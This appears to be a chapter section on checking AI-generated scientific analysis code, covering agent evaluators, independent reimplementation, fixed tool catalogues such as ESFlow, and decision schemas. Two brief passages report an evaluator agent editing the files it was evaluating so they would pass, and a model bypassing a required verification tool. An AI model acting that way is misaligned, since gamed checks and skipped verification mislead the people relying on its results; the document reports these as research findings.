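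### Comparing a plan with the code

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent called MechEvalAgent to evaluate 30 projects in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. AI agents produced 20 of the projects and human researchers produced the other ten. MechEvalAgent received the code and data as well as the written account.

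Two items on its checklist concern whether the code implements the intended method. The first is whether the code implements every step of the plan, and the second is whether each block of code computes what its description says, including the formulas for its metrics. In 23.3% of projects, the code failed the first check. In one human-written project, for instance, the paper reported tests of resistance to attacks, but the repository had no code for them.

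Another part of the evaluation repeats the experiment using the plan and code but not the original report. This exposed an error in a project on how a model predicts acronyms. The report gave a correlation of 0.66, while the repeated experiment gave 0.72. The original code had calculated the correlation on only the first 20 examples, which the report did not mention. The formula was right, the result was in the normal range, and the human reviewer had missed the error.

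Human reviewers also found errors that the agent missed. In one project, the reported effect of a neuron came from a translation task alone, when it should have been an average over several tasks. This error too came from applying the right formula to the wrong data, so neither the agent nor the human reviewers caught all errors of this kind.

Overall, MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems that humans had identified and another 51 that they had not. These totals include crashes, missing significance tests and other faults, so they don't measure how often a method was wrong. Agreement with the human experts was above 80%, but fell to about 45% on average when the researchers withheld the code or prevented the evaluator from running it. Only one expert reviewed each project, and all the experts were among the study's own researchers. In early runs, the evaluator sometimes edited the files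 it was evaluating to make them pass, so the researchers had to restrict its access.

What a reviewing model finds depends on its instructions. *InterveneBench* (2026) uses a prompt to check whether the output contradicts the chosen model. It gives the example of code for difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time between groups, when the design called for regression discontinuity, which compares cases on either side of a cut-off. *SciCoQA* (2026) asks a model to find mismatches between a paper and its code in formulas, algorithms or logic, but excludes differences in adjustable settings such as the learning rate. That exclusion makes sense for machine-learning repositories but would be risky in statistics, where a setting can determine whether the code estimates an odds ratio or a risk ratio.

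*Dude* (2026) extends this approach by searching both from the paper to the code and from the code to the paper. The second direction helps catch additions that the paper never mentions. For example, a reviewer who starts from the statement "we calculated the correlation" may stop after finding code that calculates it, without noticing that the code uses only 20 examples. Starting from the code would require the reviewer to explain that limit.

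### Writing the program a second time

A second implementation can expose a wrong method even if nobody notices it in the code. Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *An Analyst-Inspector Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility of LLMs in Data Science*, tested a version of this idea on 1,032 data-analysis questions. An "analyst" model received a question and produced a written workflow, code and an answer. An "inspector", GPT-4o, received the workflow and a little context such as file names, but not the question or the analyst's code. It wrote its own code from the workflow, and the analysis counted as reproducible if both programs gave the same result.

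Across the five models and three collections of questions, reproducible analyses were correct more often than irreproducible ones. When the analyst revised its irreproducible analyses after feedback from the inspector, their accuracy rose by an average of 4.15%. Reproducibility is therefore some evidence that an analysis is correct.

Reproducibility is far from proof that an analysis is correct, though. On DiscoveryBench, the hardest collection, o3-mini with inspector feedback produced reproducible analyses for 71.55% of questions. No combination of model and prompt answered more than 35.56% correctly, so at least half of those reproducible analyses were wrong according to the answer key. The check also rejected analyses with correct answers. On StatQA, an easier collection, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered about 81% of questions correctly, but at most 53.5% of its analyses were reproducible. All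 five models are old, and newer ones may write more complete workflows, but a reproducible analysis could still be wrong.

That limitation follows from what the inspector receives. Suppose the analyst adapts the odds-ratio template and writes in its workflow, "Calculate the risk ratio." The inspector will probably write a correct risk-ratio program and get 2.00, which conflicts with the analyst's 2.67 and exposes the error. But if the workflow says, "In each group, divide the people with the event by those without it, then divide the results," the inspector will also get 2.67. The workflow describes the code accurately, but both are wrong for the request. Zeng and colleagues intend a human to read the workflow after this check, and someone who knows the definition of risk could notice the problem in that one sentence more easily than in the whole program.

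It is reasonable to expect two models given the same template to make the same error, since both would start from the same formula and could keep it for the same reason. No published experiment seems to have measured this. Suppose each model keeps the wrong formula in 20% of runs. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree, they are right in 64 of 68 cases, or 94%. If they always make the error on the same requests, they agree every time and are right 80% of the time, no better than one model alone.

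Models can make the same error even without a common template. In an early test by Zhang and colleagues, models from two different companies returned the same wrong estimate, 5.075, when the reference value was 1.428. Both had called the same statistical function on data that covered too narrow a range. Zeng and colleagues also warn that the analyst and inspector may make the same mistake.

Eigner and colleagues therefore require each tool to work from the original claim rather than translate another tool's code. They also prefer tools that use different kinds of evidence, such as a formal proof and a numerical calculation, though they note that even independently developed programs often fail on the same cases. For template-based analysis, this means giving the second model the request and the data but not the template, the first script or the search results. As with the systems that compare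 drafts written with and without an example, this works only if the second model can produce the method without help.

An established library function can serve as the second implementation if it receives the right inputs. The "relative_risk" function in SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, takes the number of events and the total number of people in each group. With inputs of 40, 100, 20 and 100, it returns 2.00. If a model replaces the totals with the template's counts of people without the event, the inputs become 40, 60, 20 and 80, and the function returns 2.67.

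## Running methods from a fixed catalogue instead of adapting scripts

A system can also prevent the model from writing the formula at all. Experts write and test a set of procedures, and the model picks one and fills in its parameters. For the running example, the model's entire output might be:

```yaml
tool: risk_ratio
inputs:
  file: patients.csv
  group_column: group
  treated: treated
  control: control
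  event_column: event
```

A separate program, the engine, finds the tested function called "risk_ratio", runs it on the file and prints 2.00 under a label that comes with the function. The model can't keep an odds-ratio formula and rename its output, because it edits neither the formula nor the label. It can still make other mistakes:

| Mistake in the model's output | Result | Would the user notice? |
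|---|---|---|
| Chooses "odds_ratio" | 2.67, labelled as an odds ratio | Yes, if they read the label |
| Exchanges treated and control | 0.50, labelled as a risk ratio | Only if the result lists the groups |
| Chooses a file of treatment cycles | A risk ratio per cycle instead of per woman | Only if the result gives the unit |

The first mistake is choosing the wrong one of several easily confused entries, but here the label exposes it. The label doesn't help if the model then describes the number wrongly. *Domain-Grounded Tool Orchestration for LLM-Guided Scientific Analysis* (Lee, Jourdain and colleagues, 2026) describes a catalogue of tools for ParaView, a program that visualises simulations. GPT-4o-mini, an old model, chose tools reliably but interpreted only 41% of 34 test results correctly. With the relevant fact from an expert's reference file in the prompt, it interpreted 91% correctly.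 A statistics catalogue could similarly return each odds ratio with a warning that it does not mean "times as likely".

### Writing a workflow instead of a program

*Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?* (Zhou, Qian and Leung, 2026) compares this design with ordinary code generation. The paper's system, ESFlow, has 24 tools for analysing rivers and land water in E3SM, a climate model. Each tool is a Python function with a short description of its inputs, allowed values and outputs. Software compiles these descriptions into a catalogue, which is the only information about the tools that the language model receives. The model writes a workflow file that lists the tools to run and connects their inputs and outputs. ESFlow's engine checks this file against the catalogue and runs the steps in order. If a step fails, the engine skips every step that depends on it.

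| Task | Steps |
|---|---|
| Summarise river flow at six gauges | 3 |
| Map global runoff | 3 |
| Compare modelled evaporation from soil and plants with satellite data | 5 |
| Compare modelled and observed flow in six river basins | 6 |
| Compare how often rivers reach different flow levels | 6 |
| Calculate the water balance of six basins | 13 |
| Evaluate the whole water cycle of six basins | 23 |

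The six models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Phi-4. Each attempted every task four times with the catalogue and four times by writing its own Python, for 168 runs per condition. For the Python runs, the prompt contained the file paths, variable names and structure of the data. A run succeeded only if its final numbers exactly matched those of a hand-made reference workflow. Runs that crashed then got up to three repair attempts.

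| Outcome | Catalogue, first attempt | Catalogue, after repair | Python, first attempt | Python, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 137 (82%) | 143 (85%) | 9 (5%) | 15 (9%) |
| Silent failure | 8 (5%) | 8 (5%) | 27 (16%) | 66 (39%) |
| Obviously wrong | 0 | 3 | 21 | 37 |
| Crash or missing output | 23 | 14 | 111 | 50 |

A user who discarded the crashes and obviously wrong results would be left with the successes and silent failures. After repair, 8 of the 151 remaining catalogue results were wrong (5%), compared with 66 of the 81 remaining Python results (81%). Repair stopped 61 Python runs from crashing, but 39 of them became silent failures. The three strongest models, Opus, GPT-5 and Gemini, produced 26 of these 39. With the catalogue, all 84 of their runs succeeded after repair.

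Most of the silent failures in Python were errors of method. Zhou and colleagues attribute 24 of the first 27 to units, weighting or the choice of algorithm. In one run, GPT-5 did not account for coastal grid cells being partly ocean, which changed the basin averages by 1 to 2%. The ESFlow tools handle such details internally. All eight silent failures with the catalogue occurred because o4-mini supplied wrong parameters. In all four of its water-balance runs, it wrote the years as "[1985, 1989]", so a correct tool analysed two years instead of five.

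A workflow can also combine correct tools into a wrong formula. For example, the water balance is precipitation minus evaporation minus runoff, but in three runs Haiku failed to subtract runoff during repair, and the results were obviously wrong. The same could happen with the two ratios if the catalogue had separate tools for computing odds and for dividing two numbers. A single tool for the whole risk ratio would prevent this, but it could do nothing else. Smaller tools cover more requests but leave more of the formula to the model. The operators in RADAR, the system by Yan and colleagues, are an extreme case, since a general step such as Query can contain almost any calculation.

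### How far the comparison depends on covered tasks

The catalogue could handle all seven tasks, and some tools, such as "plot_water_balance_basins", fit them very closely. The 82% is therefore a success rate for requests that the catalogue covers. If a laboratory's catalogue covered half of its requests and the system declined the rest, the system would complete 41% of all requests at the same success rate.

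In the journal's public discussion of *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?*, an anonymous referee asked whether the Python scripts could call the same tools. The paper describes the scripts as standalone, so the models apparently had to write every operation themselves. If so, the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of reusing tested code from the benefit of preventing new code. A script that imported the tested functions might have done nearly as well.

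The referee also asked whether the grading distinguished real errors from rounding differences and equivalent methods. Some silent failures used bilinear instead of conservative regridding (two ways of transferring values to another grid), which can be a poor choice without being a blunder like a missing unit conversion. Agents now commonly explore the data before writing a script, but these models did not, and newer models would probably write better scripts. The 5% is therefore a poor guide to current agents. The difference in the kinds of error is more convincing because it follows from where the formula is stored.

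*CMIP-Forge* (Pantiukhin, Shapkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a climate research agent that is a compromise between the two designs. The agent can write its own Python, but it is also given tested functions for jobs such as averaging over the globe. Before the code runs, a program inspects it, blocks some known errors and warns about others, such as an average that ignores the different sizes of grid cells. The researchers added these checks because instructions in the prompt had not been enough. The agent can handle requests that nobody foresaw, but it can also ignore the tested functions, and the inspection only covers errors on its list.

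Newer models lose little accuracy in such a hybrid. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026), all five Anthropic models tested and the three newest GPT-5.6 variants did at least as well calling tools from Python as using structured requests. But the surrounding code could still alter or relabel a tool's result.

### A statistics tool with two environments

Eigner and colleagues, who proposed the perturbation test, also describe a catalogue for statistics. The user supplies data and an analysis plan, with optional claims such as "group B scores higher than group A". An AI agent then runs the analysis in two environments. The first is a Python server with 19 fixed procedures, including t-tests, Fisher's exact test, correlations and regression models. The second is R, for which the agent writes its own scripts, so only the Python half is a fixed catalogue. The process has five steps:

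1. Both environments confirm that they have the same data file, by its fingerprint, row count and column names.
2. Fourteen default rules settle details that the plan leaves open. For example, tests are two-sided with a significance level of 0.05, and there is no correction for multiple testing.
3. If the plan does not name a family of tests, the tool runs both a parametric test and one based on ranks. If a claim has a direction but the plan does not say how to test it, the tool runs one-sided and two-sided versions.
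4. The agent writes all the code for both environments and freezes it before the first call, so it can't change a setting after seeing a p-value.
5. The tool compares the results number by number, with a tolerance of one part in a million for direct formulas and one in 10,000 for iterative fits.

This comparison would easily expose a mismatch if one environment returned an odds ratio and the other a risk ratio. But the same agent prepares both analyses, so if it misreads the plan, both could return the same wrong value, 2.67. Eigner and colleagues describe the tool but don't evaluate it, so there is no figure for how many errors it catches.

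Default rules can also be wrong for a particular job. For example, leaving out the correction for multiple testing by default would be a serious mistake in an analysis of 20,000 genes. But the tool records which rule it applied, so a user can find the choice without searching the code.

### Refusing when the nearest method is tempting

If a request needs a method outside the catalogue, the Python server reports that the method is unavailable, and the agent must not imitate it with other tools. Without this rule, an agent in the running example could present an odds ratio as the risk ratio. Eigner and colleagues list Fisher's exact test among their procedures but do not list a risk ratio by name. SciPy's version of that test takes the same four counts and returns an odds ratio, here 2.67, with its p-value. Because this number comes from a tested function, it would look more trustworthy than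 one from an improvised script.

The rule should still allow legitimate routes to a risk ratio, such as log-binomial regression, if the catalogue's regression tool accepts the necessary setting.

Models don't always decline when they should. Zhou and colleagues report that some models build a workflow from the available tools even when the request is outside the catalogue's scope. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of tasks. In one category, the second task in each pair lacked a tool it needed. A model got credit for a pair only if it completed the first task and declined the second. Scores averaged 67% and ranged from 38.0% for GPT-4o to 96.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always declined the second task if they had completed the first. But this category was the easiest of eight, and the score does not show what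 happens when a close substitute is available. In another case, Opus 4.7 bypassed a required verification tool by using a different one.

Software can enforce some refusals. *GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) describes a system for business data that checks whether a query reproduces the company's approved formula for a metric. Across four models, no query violated the rules that the software enforced on filters and data access. But even the strongest model sometimes failed to refuse a metric that had no approved definition, because the system relied on the model to recognise such requests. If the user instead selected "risk ratio" from a list, ordinary software could check whether the catalogue had it.

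In a narrow field, software can even choose the method. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a Python library for comparing the results of AI evaluations. The library's "compare()" function selects the confidence interval and the test based on the type of data, the sample size and the set-up.

### Recording the decisions instead of fixing the code

For analyses that no catalogue covers, *Code availability is not enough* (Zhang and Peng, 2026) proposes a schema that lists the decisions in an analysis. It describes the steps that lead to a result, unlike an output schema. Each entry states a step's objective, decision and rationale, and the variables the step uses and produces. For the risk ratio, the decision might read "divide the share of treated people with the event by the share of controls with the event". A language model generates code from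 the entries. An epidemiologist can check the decision without reading the code, or replace it and generate an alternative analysis.

Zhang and Peng wrote a schema of 14 entries for a published study of smoking, and the code generated from it reproduced the study's coefficients. They also used a project in which 29 teams analysed whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. A model extracted schemas from 25 teams' descriptions of their methods and wrote the scripts. All 25 scripts ran, but six odds ratios differed noticeably from the published ones.

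In two of the six cases, the schema was right, but the code reshaped the data incorrectly without raising an error. In a third, the model formula was right, but R's default settings made the coefficient describe the effect in one reference league, while the original software had averaged the effect across leagues. Two other teams' reports were wrong or ambiguous, and the last difference remains unexplained. A schema of decisions makes the intended method easier to review, but the generated code still needs a test. Where a tested procedure exists, the decision could name it, and no code would need to be generated.

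### Coverage, upkeep and inherited errors

Someone has to write and test every tool in the catalogue. Zhou and colleagues estimate that registering an existing script takes 10 to 15 lines of description. Lee and colleagues needed about 400 lines of Python and a 60-line reference file to add four tools. *CURATE* (2026) describes a catalogue of workflow modules to which a model adds new ones when the stored modules are not enough. This extends coverage quickly, but the new modules need the same checks as any other generated script.

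A larger catalogue is also harder to use. ESFlow's catalogue takes about 7,000 tokens for 24 tools. At that rate, 1,000 tools would take about 290,000, and the system would probably need a search step again, which could return similar but wrong tools. Even with 24 tools, there were problems during development. When the catalogue listed several evaporation datasets without their internal variable names, every model guessed the wrong variable. Zhou and colleagues solved this by keeping only one dataset per variable and stating the variable's exact name.

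If a new version of E3SM changes its variable names or output conventions, an old tool may also keep running but return wrong numbers. Zhou and colleagues recommend tying each version of the library to a version of the climate model and rerunning tests with known answers.

The most serious risk is an error inside a tool. If somebody registers the odds-ratio formula as "risk_ratio", every user gets 2.67 under a trusted label. Rerunning the workflow, even with another model, will not reveal the error, because each run calls the same function. The referee pointed out that the ESFlow benchmark might also have missed such an error if the reference workflows used the same tools.

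Code that models write from scratch can also share errors. In the first ESFlow task, five of the six models averaged daily river flows over each month before looking for extremes. With a catalogue, though, the maintainers have one function to test and correct. A discriminating test on the running example's data, run before each release, would catch the false "risk_ratio" for everyone. ESFlow also saves the library's version with every workflow, so if an error gets through, the maintainers can work out which results to recalculate.
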